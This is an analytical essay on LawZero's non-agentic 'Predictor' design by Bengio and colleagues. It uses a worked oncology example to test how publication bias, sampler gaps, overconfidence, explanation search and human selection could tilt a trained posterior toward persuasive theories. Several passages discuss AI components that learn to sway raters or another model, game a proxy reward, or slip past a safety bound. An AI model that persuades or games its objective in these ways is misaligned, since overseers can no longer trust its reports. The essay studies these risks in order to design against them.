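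Bengio and colleagues say the assumption is an unproved premise that any implementation would have to test. They propose reading the system's explanations and comparing its answers about whether a claim is true with its answers about whether people make it. They also suggest testing the system on pairs of queries that differ only in syntax, on paraphrases and translations, on claims that imply or contradict one another, and on subjects where the training data contain mostly communication acts.

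These tests would reveal a system that confused the two syntaxes. But most of them check consistency, and a system that assigned A a probability of 97% in every paraphrase and language would pass, even if the ten reviews had a single source. A harder test would use theories that most specialists once accepted and later experiments refuted. Developers could train the system only on records from before the refutation and see whether it was less confident in the accepted theory than the specialists were. A single case would prove little, since a well-supported theory can still turn out false. Across many cases, though, the system's stated probabilities should match how often the theories survived.

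### Which claims reach the record

Even if ten specialists reach their conclusions independently, the system may not receive a fair sample of specialists' conclusions. Journals may prefer papers with a clear and surprising theory. Other authors may then repeat those papers' claims more often, and cite the papers more often when they do.

Publication affects which conclusions appear at all. Suppose journals accept every paper that endorses A but only one in ten that endorses B, because B makes a dull story. If A is true, 90 of every 100 groups write a paper for A, and all 90 appear. The other 10 write a paper for B, and 1 appears. If B is true, 60 papers for A appear and 4 for B. Among published papers, the share that endorses A is therefore 90 out of 91 if A is true and 60 out of 64 if B is true:

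likelihood ratio of a published paper for A = (90/91) / (60/64) = 1.05

The ratio has fallen from 1.5 to 1.05 because nearly every published paper supports A, whether or not A is true. Ten independent papers supporting A now raise the probability of A from 33% to 46%, whereas a system that ignored the journals' preference would arrive at 97%. A published paper supporting B would favour B by almost 6 to 1, because journals reject most such papers.

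To make this correction, the system has to know or infer the acceptance rates. It can't learn them from the published papers alone, because those could look much the same whether few groups endorsed B or many did and journals rejected most of their papers. Clinical trial registries help because they list many studies before anyone knows the results. Conference abstracts and grant records might help too. Theories have no such registry, and an oncologist who considers B and drops it because it seems unpublishable may leave no record.

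Even a few missing papers can matter. If the system counted the ten published papers for A and also three groups that had endorsed B but failed to publish, A's probability would be 31%, slightly lower than before anyone had written on the question. With only one such group, A's probability would be 88%.

Repetition affects how many sources appear to support a theory, as in the example of the ten reviews that copied one source, and citations can affect how reliable each source appears. Bengio and colleagues want the system to use metadata to weight sources by reliability, and citation counts are an obvious choice. If appealing papers attract more citations than their accuracy deserves, a system that trusts highly cited work will give A's supporters too much weight. Raising the ratio from 1.5 to 2 for each of ten independent papers would increase A's probability from 97% to 99.8%.

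The formal design does represent selection, through a variable attached to each dataset entry that records which statement was chosen for that position. The posterior takes account of these choices as well as the statements. This matters because an observation in this design is always a statement found to be true, so an unpublished paper has no entry of its own. In principle, a prior that linked selection to a theory's appeal could produce the correction above.

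The paper does not say how to build such a prior. Its causal models assign mechanisms to statements about the world but not to the selection variables, which the paper treats as external causes. A journal's preferences could still appear in a causal model as ordinary facts about the journal. The paper also requires that a growing dataset eventually reveal everything about the true causal model that observable facts could reveal. A biased record can meet this requirement if the system accounts for the bias, but every actual record of a scientific field is finite.

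Bengio and colleagues think a dataset is very unlikely to produce a posterior that causes some particular effect unless someone engineers it to. That may be right about harmful plots, which need many coordinated errors. A tilt toward appealing theories is a simpler error, because it requires only that many editors and authors have similar tastes. It could also grow over time if papers inspired by the system's own theories enter later datasets.

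### When compression favours the truth

The argument for factual dominance assumes that a learner looking for short explanations will tend to find true ones. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested a related idea in ordinary language-model training, where reducing prediction error also shortens the code needed to store the text. Krestnikov trained models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Nothing in the texts marked which solution was correct.

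In one version, the wrong solutions contained random errors. In the other, wrong solutions to the same type of problem all followed the same false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c instead of ab + ac. The question was which solution the trained model would assign a higher probability to.

Krestnikov compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of all the wrong solutions that the error generator could produce. On this measure, a model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training data scores exactly 50%. Comparing the correct solution with a single wrong one would be misleading. If a problem had 12 possible wrong solutions and such a model couldn't predict which one would appear, it would give 50% to the correct solution and about 4% to each wrong one. The correct solution would always be more probable than the wrong one, even though the model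 has no bias toward correctness.

| Model size | Correct solution's share, random errors | Correct solution's share, one false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million parameters | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

The largest of these models modestly favoured correct solutions over random errors, and the result was similar (59.4%) on a separate set of problems. The low scores of the smaller models don't show that they preferred errors, because small models also give some probability to wrong solutions they were never trained on. No model favoured correct solutions over those that followed a consistent false rule. Those scores fall slightly below 50% mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter. The scores ranged from 46.7% to 49.3% among solutions of equal length.

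Larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, showed the same pattern on new problems. The correct solution's share was 54.5–56.8% against random errors and 49.3–50.7% against a consistent rule. When Krestnikov used errors that looked varied but that a model could learn to predict from a digit in the problem, the share fell to 43–45%. But the correct solution still had more probability than the particular error used in training, so the models may just have become less confident in it rather than come to prefer the errors.

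How often an error appeared also mattered. The model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when correct solutions made up 40% of the data and a consistent false rule supplied the rest, and in 90% of pairs when correct solutions made up 20%. Random errors had a much weaker effect. With four different random errors for every correct solution, the 86-million-parameter model still gave the correct one 36% of the probability, well above the 20% that copying the frequencies would give.

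These results suggest that a persuasive theory can do damage by leading many specialists to make the same mistake. If ten specialists make ten unrelated mistakes, a learner can't predict the mistakes and may come to favour whatever the accurate specialists agree on. But a mistake that all ten share is as predictable as the truth, and training failed to filter out consistent errors like this.

The evidence about compression itself is weaker. If shorter rules had an advantage, a false rule should lose more probability as it gets longer. Krestnikov tested false rules that stored 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. In the 86-million-parameter model, the correct solution's share was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, so it didn't rise with the length of the false rule. An earlier version of the paper claimed that the preference for correct solutions grows with the length of the false rule, but Krestnikov has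 withdrawn that claim. He now treats compression as a motivation for the experiments rather than a mechanism they measured. The one-constant result is also an exception to the main pattern, because the model modestly favoured the correct solution over a consistent false rule, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for it.

The experiments don't test LawZero's design directly. The models were small, predicted raw text, and had no information about sources. The corpora also lacked separate measurements showing which solutions were correct, whereas the oncologists have trial records that favour B. A posterior that included such measurements could reject a consistent error that Krestnikov's models accepted. But the results count against relying on compression alone, particularly for theories that nobody has tested yet.

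### Whether the labels work

Even a correctly sorted dataset might not have the intended effect on a neural network, because a communication act still contains the words of the claim. If the network is trained on ten thousand records in which somebody endorses A, it might become more inclined to accept A, regardless of the labels. The exact posterior has no such tendency, but an approximation could.

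LawZero cites Anthropic's finding that training a model on text that mentions undesirable behaviour makes it more likely to reproduce that behaviour. LawZero uses this to argue for separating factual statements from communication acts, since the Predictor would then have no incentive to imitate what it reads. The finding also shows that ordinary networks don't reliably separate a description of a behaviour from the behaviour itself. Krestnikov cites earlier work in which models trained on conflicting information tended to follow the more formal and better-written text. A communication act would also preserve the formality and quality of the writing, because it reports what the author wrote.

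LawZero's training differs from the training in those cases because the Predictor must estimate whether each claim is true as well as whether someone made it. It is reasonable to expect better results from this, but the 2026 paper reports no experiments that show them. Developers could test it by giving the Predictor the ten endorsements of A twice, once with metadata showing ten independent investigations and once with metadata showing ten copies of one review. If the labels work, A's probability should be about 97% in the first case and 43% in the second, and rewriting the copies in better prose should not change the second figure.

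## Approximation errors and explanations chosen for their effect on the model's estimate

Suppose the oncologists had a neutral prior and a dataset that gave every review its proper weight. The exact posterior would then give theory A a probability of one third. A real network only approximates that posterior, and its errors can favour A even if nobody rewards it for persuasion. The network may never try theory B, or it may consider an argument for A that shifts its estimate too far.

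### Theories the sampler never tries

Trajectory balance can't penalize the omission of a theory that never comes up in training, so a sampler that outputs only A can have zero loss on everything it visits once it has learned Z = 1 (in units of A's score) instead of 3. A sampler that almost always outputs A can have an average loss close to zero. Suppose Z stays at 1 and each of the two routes to B has a small probability ε. The loss on either route is (log ε)², which is large, but the sampler takes these routes so rarely that they add only 2ε(log ε)² to the average loss on its own outputs. That is 0.42 when ε is 1% and 0.0004 when ε is one in a million. The average loss is therefore lower when the sampler almost never outputs B than when it outputs B occasionally.

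Developers add random exploration to prevent this. Random guessing would find B's 12-bit description about once in 4,096 tries, but it would practically never find a theory that takes 1,000 bits to write. The network has to use the theories it has already scored to predict where other good ones lie. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues compared this to a visually impaired person searching for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. The searcher can reason by analogy with mountains already climbed, but can't be sure of having found them all without visiting every spot.

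Missing a theory also makes the system overconfident in the others, because the probabilities must add up to one. If the sampler finds theories that together hold only two thirds of the posterior, it overstates the probability of each by half. Missing B raises A's estimated probability from 33% to 100%.

Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system every existing human theory as a hypothesis. The system would then consider theory B if anyone has published it. It would still score each theory by its prior and likelihood, so a popular theory that fits the records badly would get a low probability. They accept that including existing theories doesn't guarantee that the system will discover better ones that nobody has proposed.

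The list also affects the search, because people tend to propose and publish theories they find convincing. Suppose 20 theories are equally probable on the evidence, and 10 of them are convincing and 10 dull. People have proposed 8 of the convincing ones and 2 of the dull ones. The system finds all 10 of these on the list, and has some chance of finding each of the others by itself:

| Chance of finding an unlisted theory | Theories found without the list | Theories found with the list | Convincing theories' share of outputs, with the list |
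|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10 | 80% |
| 30% | 6 | 13 | 66% |
| 90% | 18 | 19 | 52% |

Without the list, the theories the system found would on average be half convincing and half dull. With the list, it finds more theories but outputs the convincing ones more often than equally probable dull ones. This creates pressure toward persuasiveness even though approval isn't part of the score. The list still seems worth having, since overlooking 14 of 20 good theories is worse than a tilt toward convincing ones among 13. The tilt could be larger than in the table if the network uses the listed theories to learn where to search, because it would then try variations on single-gene stories first.

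Developers could measure the problem by leaving some known theories off the list and checking how often the sampler finds them unaided. If it found popular theories more often than obscure ones with the same score, the search would be biased.

Limited computing power can also lower the score of a theory that the system does find. In the 2025 design, the network that answers questions may also estimate how probable the data are under each theory. Bengio and colleagues expect it to underestimate this likelihood when a theory's predictions take a lot of computation to work out. They consider this useful in many cases. For example, a system without the computing power to solve the equations of quantum physics for large molecules should rely on chemistry instead.

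For the oncologists, the effect could favour the wrong theory. B requires predicting how poor absorption and fast clearance combine in each patient, which takes more work than checking for A's single gene. If the network recovers only 0.02 of B's 0.16 likelihood, the trial records no longer distinguish the theories and A's probability rises to 80%. Readers may prefer A for much the same reason, since its consequences are easier to follow.

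### Overconfidence in trained posteriors

The best evidence on whether trained networks overstate their certainty comes from simulation-based inference. Scientists in many fields use it when they have a simulator that produces data from chosen settings, but no formula for the probability of the data. They run the simulator many times and use the results to approximate a posterior over the settings. Several methods train a neural network to make this approximation.

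Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference*, tested the main methods of the time and found that all of them could give overconfident posteriors. This included neural posterior estimation, even though its training objective, like LawZero's, is lowest at the exact posterior.

The study measured expected coverage, which is how often the regions a method reports for an unknown setting contain the true value. A method's 95% regions should contain it 95% of the time. If they contain it only 80% of the time, the method is overconfident. Researchers can check this by choosing the true values themselves, simulating data and counting how often the regions contain them.

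*Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) revisits the study and argues that overconfidence is worse for science than underconfidence. Scientists make progress by ruling out theories. An underconfident posterior would leave both A and B open, and the oncologists might run a trial they didn't need. An overconfident one could lead them to discard B before anyone had tested it. The paper therefore argues that developers should aim to avoid overconfidence, since perfect approximation isn't feasible.

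Hermans and colleagues found that combining several trained approximations into an ensemble gave more reliable results, though they claimed only that this mitigates the problem. They also called for methods that err on the side of caution. They tested the methods available at the time, and researchers have since introduced others, including score-based models. The unknowns in their tests were settings of an existing simulator rather than theories written in words, so the effect may differ in size in LawZero's design.

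The coverage test would also work for theories that are programs. Developers could draw a theory from the prior, use it to generate artificial trial records, and check whether the system's 95% set includes it. But they would need separate results for convincing and dull theories, because with equal numbers of each, the set could include the true theory 99% of the time when it was convincing and 91% when it was dull, and still average 95%.

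### Epistemic caution

In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues address confident errors with a property they call epistemic caution. They choose a tolerance ρ and say the Predictor fails on a query if its probability is within ρ/2 of 0 or 1 while the exact posterior is more than ρ away from that value. With ρ = 0.1, the Predictor would fail by giving A more than 95% when the posterior gives it less than 90%. A Predictor is epistemically cautious if the share of users' queries on which it fails shrinks to zero as training continues.

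The proof first shows that any failure involves an error larger than ρ/2. It then assumes that, with enough training, errors larger than any fixed size become vanishingly rare among users' queries, so failures must become vanishingly rare too. The result depends almost entirely on this convergence assumption (Assumption 4.13). The paper gives no rate of convergence, so developers can't use the result to tell how much computing power would be enough.

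Some serious errors also don't count as failures. If the Predictor gives A 80% when the posterior gives it 33%, the answer passes at a tolerance of ρ = 0.1 because 80% isn't close enough to certainty. It would fail at a tolerance of 0.5, but the paper states its result for small tolerances. The test compares answers only with the posterior, so a Predictor that matched a biased posterior exactly would never fail.

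Even if the Predictor rarely fails, its failures can make up a large share of its confident answers. Suppose researchers ask it about 1,000 new theories. It gives more than 95% to the 10 theories that the posterior puts above 95%, but also to 5 that the posterior puts below 90%. Those 5 failures are only 0.5% of all its answers, but a third of its confident ones. If these errors fall mainly on convincing theories, the researchers will have trouble spotting them.

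The guarantee is weakest for unusual questions. The authors acknowledge that after any finite amount of training, a Predictor may be overconfident on some rare queries, just as an established theory can fail when an experiment tests new conditions. They suggest using wider confidence intervals where safety matters. But if one query in a thousand is about new theories, the Predictor could fail on all of them and still have an overall failure rate of only 0.1%.

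### What the safety bound covers

The paper's main safety theorem is about larger, coordinated errors. Designers first specify a harmful event. A Predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it, with a guardrail that can withhold its answers, raises the log-odds of that event by more than a chosen limit. At every step of training,

probability that the Predictor is dangerous ≤ C × R

The theorem groups randomly initialized networks by training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply a group's share.

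Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm takes many errors that fit together. They imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 critical turns with each of 100 users. If one network in 100 made each error, and the errors were independent, the share of networks making all 10,000 would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, since the theorem doesn't assume independence. They argue that C should be small too, because training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers.

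This is a reasonable argument against a hidden plan, but the oncologists could lose three years because of one wrong probability. The paper explicitly leaves out harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also covers only harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause.

Errors can also be correlated without any plan behind them. A network that underestimates the likelihood of complicated mechanisms will misjudge hundreds of theories in the same direction, so multiplying the small probabilities of the individual errors would make this pattern look far rarer than it is. The theorem allows for such patterns, because they would raise C or R, but according to the paper neither number is directly computable in practice. Starting from a pretrained language model would also change the comparison, because the initial networks would already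 share tendencies learned from human writing.

### How the Explainer works

A network's immediate answer can miss something that a few steps of reasoning would reveal. LawZero's Explainer is meant to help with this. It works in four steps:

1. The Explainer proposes a statement z that may help to answer a question y. If y is "theory A is true", z might be "every resistant tumour carries the same mutation".
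2. The Predictor estimates the probability of z, and the software draws "true" or "false" with that probability.
3. The Predictor estimates y given the result.
4. The software repeats this, often with several linked statements, and averages the estimates.

The Explainer therefore needs some basis for choosing statements. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested training a GFlowNet to seek short explanations that reduce uncertainty about the answer to a particular question. This could create a new incentive to persuade the Predictor, because an argument that moves its estimate from 50% to 95% reduces its uncertainty whether or not the argument is sound. The Explainer could learn which arguments shift the Predictor's estimate more than they should, much as a model trained on approval learns which arguments raters accept too easily.

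The 2025 paper also requires each explanation to be internally coherent, as measured by the joint probability of its statements. This would exclude many far-fetched stories, but it gives shorter explanations another advantage. Three independent statements that are each 90% likely have a joint probability of 73%, and four have 66%. An explanation can also score well by listing several probable facts that favour A and omitting those that favour B.

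### When the choice of explanation can't matter

These incentives would be harmless if the Predictor's probabilities were fully consistent with one another. Write Q for the Predictor's probability. For any statement z, the rules of probability require

Q(y) = Q(z) × Q(y given z) + (1 − Q(z)) × Q(y given not z)

The left-hand side is the direct answer, and the right-hand side is the average result of the Explainer's procedure when it proposes z. The two are equal for every z, so the choice of z can't change the estimate on average.

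Suppose the Predictor gives A a probability of one third, and gives a 20% probability to the statement that every resistant tumour carries the mutation. If the statement is true, A is certain, and if it is false, the probability of A falls to one in six. The average is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1/6, which is still one third. The Explainer can choose statements that could change the estimate a lot or very little, but the average, weighted by probability, stays the same. This also holds for a longer chain of statements, even if the Explainer chooses each one after seeing the earlier results, because the equation applies at each step.

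The balance holds only if z is chosen before the software draws its truth value and every result is counted. If the software kept only the runs that ended in the most certain answer, it would keep those in which every tumour carried the mutation, and A would rise from 33% to 100%. A search for explanations that reduce uncertainty must therefore choose which statements to consider, without choosing which finished runs to keep based on their results.

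### When it can

Real networks aren't fully consistent. Suppose y is the claim that a second drug would restore the response, and the Predictor's direct estimate is 0.5. The Explainer proposes z, that the resistant tumours share a mutation. The Predictor gives Q(z) = 0.6, Q(y given z) = 0.9 and Q(y given not z) = 0.2. The average is now

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

The estimate has risen by 12 points without any new evidence. A different statement, with a probability of 0.5, might give 0.6 if true and 0.2 if false, for an average of 0.40. The answer depends on which statement the Explainer proposes, and an objective that rewards certainty would give 0.62 a higher score than 0.40 because it is further from 0.5.

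A wider search makes this worse. Suppose the correct answer is 50%, and the estimate after considering any one statement has a random error of typically 5 percentage points. If the Explainer picked statements without regard to their effect, the estimates would be right on average. If it tried 100 statements and chose whichever moved the estimate furthest, the result would typically be about 14 points off. If the Predictor's errors tended to favour familiar mechanisms, the chosen statement would usually move the estimate towards the familiar theory.

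However, an Explainer is useful only because the estimates can be inconsistent. If the equation always held, averaging over z would give the same result as the direct answer while using more computation. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a proof sketch, which can justify much more confidence in a conjecture than a network's immediate guess. Similarly, the 0.62 in the earlier example may be a better estimate than the 0.5. The equation shows only that at least one of the four probabilities is wrong, but not which one.

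In response to the worry about plausible but misleading explanations, LawZero says that the Explainer only proposes statements and the Predictor judges each one. The training objective penalizes inconsistent probabilities, so LawZero argues that an explanation can't be plausible at each step and misleading in its conclusion without incurring a penalty. Users can also read the statements and question the Predictor about them.

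This reply is convincing if computing power is unlimited, because training would then remove every inconsistency. But the equation should hold for every pair of y and z, and a million statements form about a trillion pairs, so training with limited computing power can check only a small sample. If the penalty were the squared difference, the 12-point gap would add 0.0144 to the loss on that pair. If one training query in a million resembled it, the gap would add only about 0.00000001 to the average loss. Training would therefore put little pressure on the model to correct the gap, while rewarding an Explainer for reducing uncertainty would give it an incentive to find the gap.

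More computing power probably helps overall, even if the Explainer also uses it. In the random-error example, the final error falls from about 14 points to 10 when the typical error is halved to 2.5 points and the Explainer searches 10,000 statements instead of 100. But this assumes the errors are random. A trained Explainer could learn a pattern in them and find the large ones much faster.

Accuracy would be a better reward for the Explainer. The 2026 definition requires only that its statements be relevant to the query. For learned components that choose which outside tools to use, the authors recommend defining success as an improvement in the training objective, which means moving closer to the posterior. Applying the same rule to the Explainer would remove the reward for certainty itself. Developers would still need to estimate the improvement, which they could do by comparing the accuracy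 of the estimates before and after an explanation on questions with known answers.

### A test on language models

Researchers have already tested whether reasoning moves language models in predictable directions. A consistent reasoner may expect to change its mind, but can't expect to change it in a particular direction, since it would then already have changed its estimate. Statisticians call this the martingale property. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, measured departures from it by fitting a straight line:

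change in belief = M × initial belief + constant + random error

The slope M, called the Martingale Score, is zero for a consistent reasoner. A positive score means that the higher a model's initial belief, the more its reasoning tends to raise it. With a score of 0.1, a claim that starts 10 points higher than another gains 1 point more on average.

The team tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on three kinds of question. The models forecast events from the prediction sites Metaculus and Polymarket, considered opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and used abstracts and reviews to decide whether to accept papers submitted to the ICLR conference. They reasoned alone or in a debate between two copies of the same model. GPT-4o read each stage of the reasoning and rated, from 0 to 1, how strongly it supported the claim.

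When the models reasoned alone, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions had positive scores. The average was 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for ChangeMyView. For paper review, He and colleagues report 0.086, but this matches the average absolute value of the scores in their table. The average with signs included is about 0.057.

These scores apply to a single step of reasoning, and the effect may accumulate over several steps. Suppose the score is 0.1 and a belief of 50% tends to stay there. A belief that starts at 60% would then reach about 66% after five steps, with no new evidence. If a language model starts with a slight preference for A because people often write about single genes, its reasoning could strengthen that preference.

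Telling the models to think critically made little difference. The average score was 0.072 with that instruction, 0.075 with no instruction and 0.082 when the researchers told the models to favour their initial view. The margins of error overlap. Debate gave no statistically significant score in forecasting, but in paper review all 18 scores were positive, and 11 were significant.

In forecasting, set-ups with larger Martingale Scores tended to be less accurate. He et al. measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. On their fitted line for models reasoning alone, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score just below 0.25, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 to one just above it. They did not find this relationship in paper review, and they attribute its absence to noise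 in acceptance decisions.

The main weakness is the measurement of belief. If a model writes cautiously at first and states its view plainly at the end, the judge, GPT-4o, will record a growing belief even if nothing has changed the model's view, which would give a positive score. Random errors by the judge don't explain the result as easily, because an initial belief recorded too high by chance would usually be followed by a fall, which lowers the score. Other judges mostly agreed with GPT-4o. Its ratings correlated with those of two human evaluators at 0.88 and 0.72, but each evaluator rated no more than 20 problems.

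He and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025 and did not systematically study models trained to reason by reinforcement learning. They also did not test a Predictor that assigns a probability to each statement and averages over both truth values. Their results show that ordinary language-model reasoning often lacks the consistency that LawZero's argument needs, so developers who fine-tune a language model into a Predictor would have to check that training had produced that consistency.

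A score of zero would not show that the Explainer is harmless. If reasoning raised every estimate by 12 points, the slope would be zero and the whole shift would appear in the constant. In a related test for convincing theories, developers could have readers rate how convincing each theory is, then check whether the Predictor's estimate rises more after explanations of the convincing ones. If it does, considering explanations is adding a bias toward persuasive theories. The ratings would have to stay out of training.

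### Would an ensemble do as well?

An ensemble of ordinary models might offer most of these benefits with less computation. Developers train several networks from different random starting points and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. If none of the networks learns from human ratings, training gives none of them an incentive to persuade. Developers can therefore get at least this benefit without matching a posterior, by leaving human approval out of the objective.

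An ensemble differs in how it treats rival theories. If each network searches for the single best theory, all of them should choose B, which has the higher score, so the ensemble, like any system that maximizes its score, would never output A. When two theories score about equally, the split between the networks may depend on which theory is easier to find, which could again favour the familiar one.

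In 2025, Bengio and colleagues distinguished their proposal from earlier research that sought a posterior over a network's weights. They want a single network that generates many theories, each with its proper probability. Two networks with different weights can express the same theory, so counting networks is a poor way to measure support for it.

Ensembles are more useful for finding what one sampler missed. Suppose the oncologists train ten samplers, and each has an independent 30% chance of discovering B. A sampler that finds B gives A a probability of one third, and one that misses it gives A 100%. The average for A is 80%, which is still much too high, but the chance that all ten miss B is only about 3%. Once one finds it, the developers can compute B's score, add B to the other samplers' candidates and recover the correct one third. A vote among ordinary models can't be corrected this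 way because it doesn't produce a score. But if all ten samplers started from the same list of human theories, they would probably miss the same ones.

Hermans and colleagues' findings also support using the two methods together, since the ensembles that improved reliability consisted of approximate posteriors. Neither of the papers by Bengio and colleagues compares the methods experimentally. A fair comparison could use causal diagrams small enough for researchers to compute the exact posterior. It would give the same computing budget to one large sampler, several smaller samplers and an ensemble of ordinary models, then measure how far each was from the exact posterior.

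## Human selection of outputs, models and training data

Suppose the oncologists' network has fair data, samples theory A exactly one third of the time, and reports A's probability correctly. People still decide which of its theories to discuss, which version of the system to keep and which theories to publish. Choosing which theories to discuss doesn't change the system's probabilities. They can change when developers choose which version to keep, or when published theories enter the next model's training data.

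### Choosing among samples

The oncologists draw four independent samples and take forward the one they find most convincing. They take B forward only if all four samples are B, which happens with probability (2/3)<sup>4</sup>, or about 20%. They therefore take A forward about 80% of the time, even though its posterior is one third and training never rewarded the network for persuading anyone.

This is best-of-n selection, which developers also use with a reward model in place of a reader. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give an exact formula for a finite set of outputs with no ties. Write F(y) for the probability that a single sample is no more convincing than y, and F<sup>−</sup>(y) for the probability that it is strictly less convincing. Then

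P(y wins among n samples) = F(y)<sup>n</sup> − F<sup>−</sup>(y)<sup>n</sup>

The first term is the probability that no sample ranks above y, and the second subtracts the probability that every sample ranks below y. For A, the two probabilities are 1 and 2/3, which gives the 80% above.

By the formula, selection can multiply a theory's probability by at most n, which allows a large increase when n is large. A theory that has a posterior of 0.1% and is more appealing than all its rivals will be selected from 200 samples 18% of the time. But much of the gain in appeal comes from the first few samples. Beirami and colleagues show that the selected theory is more appealing than a fresh sample at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 80% for four samples and 99.5% for 200.

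Earlier papers measured the effect of selection by the KL divergence of the winners from the original samples, and gave its value as

log n − (n − 1)/n

Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula gives only an upper limit. For four samples it gives 0.64, while the actual divergence for A and B is 0.46. As n grows, the limit rises without bound, but the actual divergence can't exceed log 3, about 1.10, which is its value when A wins every time. The formula is nearly exact for long texts, because each possible output is so improbable that samples rarely repeat.

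A small divergence can still be harmful, since 0.46 was enough to take A from 33% to 80%. The size of the divergence also doesn't show whether selection improved the theories. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports an experiment on that question, using a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges. The researchers trained a second reward model, the proxy, on the first model's labels. They then either selected outputs with high proxy scores or trained a model to produce them.

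According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score also rose at first, roughly with the square root of the divergence, and then declined. Both the rise and the decline occurred at a smaller divergence with best-of-n selection than with reinforcement learning. Larger language models gained less from optimization, and the gap between their proxy and gold scores was about as large as for smaller models. The gold score came from a model, so the experiment compares two imperfect scores rather than human taste and truth.

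The oncologists don't get even the early gain, because they prefer the less probable theory. A random sample from the posterior is correct 56% of the time, but the one they choose from four samples is correct only 40% of the time.

### When a reported probability helps

Selection changes how often people see a theory. If a system only produces samples, the only sign of a theory's probability is how often it appears, so selection destroys that information. LawZero's Predictor instead attaches a probability to each theory. Theory A is labelled 33% no matter how many samples the oncologists draw or who picks among them, so a colleague who sees only A can tell that it is more likely wrong than right.

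This works only while people report the theory's probability along with it. The oncologists might present A at a conference without its probability, leaving the audience to judge it only by its appeal. Even with the probability, the audience wouldn't know what the rival theories are. At 33%, A would deserve the first trial if it were the best of fifty theories, but here it is the worse of two.

Probabilities also help less when there are many candidates. Suppose the system lists 200 theories, each with a probability between 0.3% and 0.7%. No single theory is likely to be true, and the differences look too small to matter. A reader will probably choose the theory they find most appealing, even though a theory at 0.7% is more than twice as probable as one at 0.3%.

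Readers may also treat their own conviction as evidence. That is reasonable if it rests on information the system lacked, such as an unpublished measurement. But if it rests on A's simplicity, they are counting that simplicity twice, because the prior already accounts for it. Participants in Lombrozo's experiments with alien diseases needed disproportionately strong evidence to give up the simpler explanation, so odds of two to one for B might not be enough to make readers give up A. Nobody appears to have tested how researchers respond to probabilities attached to new theories.

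Choosing the theory with the highest reported probability has a milder problem. Suppose 18 theories each have a true posterior of 5%, other rivals share the remaining 10%, and the Predictor's estimates have random errors of typically 3 percentage points. The highest estimate will be about 10.5%, roughly twice the correct figure, because the reader has in effect selected the largest overestimate. A second, separately trained Predictor could correct this by re-estimating the leading theory's probability, provided the two don't share the same errors.

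### Choosing among models

Developers save many copies of a network during training (checkpoints) and choose one to release. If they choose the copy that users like best, approval influences which model is released even though the training loss excludes it. Requirement 3.36 of the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues is meant to prevent this. The objective, the update rule and the rule for choosing checkpoints must contain no algorithmic signal that rewards, penalizes, ranks or selects a Predictor for the consequences of deploying its answers. The ban covers consequences that developers observe, predict or desire.

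It even rules out choosing the checkpoint that makes the fewest errors after release. Suppose two checkpoints forecast how many clinics will test patients for A's gene next year. One gives a high figure, which comes true because clinics read it and buy the test. The other gives a lower figure that would have been correct if nobody had published a forecast. Choosing by accuracy after release would reward the first checkpoint for influencing the clinics.

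Applied to common ways of choosing a checkpoint, the requirement gives these results:

| Basis for choosing a checkpoint | Under Requirement 3.36 |
|---|---|
| Lowest value of the training objective | Allowed |
| Best calibration on the existing dataset | Allowed |
| Fewest errors in forecasts after release | Forbidden |
| Highest ratings from users in a trial release | Forbidden |
| Highest ratings predicted by a reward model | Forbidden |

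Bengio and colleagues let developers choose checkpoints only by metrics computed from the fixed dataset. Such a metric can still favour A. If developers marked answers against what most specialists accept, a checkpoint that overrated A would score well even if no checkpoint had been deployed. Developers could avoid this by marking factual answers only against measurements, computations and proofs, and testing separately whether the checkpoint predicts what specialists write.

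The requirement doesn't stop a Predictor from learning about its readers. It may learn to predict that people will like A, as long as this doesn't alter its estimate of whether A is true. Bengio and colleagues suggest splitting the objective:

J(Q) = J<sub>past</sub>(Q<sub>past</sub>; D) + J<sub>future</sub>(Q<sub>future</sub>; sg(Q<sub>past</sub>))

D is the fixed dataset. Q<sub>past</sub> contains the network's explanations of those data, and Q<sub>future</sub> contains its predictions about what happens later, including after deployment. The stop-gradient operator, sg, lets the second term use the explanations without changing them. An error in predicting readers' reactions to A therefore can't raise the probability the network assigns to A.

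The paper also defines a stricter, formal version of consequence-invariance, based on the shuffled futures described earlier. Bengio and colleagues haven't established whether the split objective satisfies it, and they acknowledge this is hard to certify from a system's behaviour. An outside auditor would need access to the training code and records of how the developers chose the final model.

The requirement covers customer demand only if one reads it broadly. Requirement 3.36 concerns signals within the training process and doesn't mention customers. A company that trains two Predictors properly, sells both and drops the less popular one has put no such signal into either training run. But Bengio and colleagues also write that their approach avoids any loop in which "deployment outcomes shape the selection of future Predictors". Sales are a deployment outcome, so on this broader reading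 the company breaks the rule as soon as it uses them to decide which version to keep or develop further. The broader reading fits the requirement's purpose better, because choosing by popularity has the same effect whether a program or a person makes the choice.

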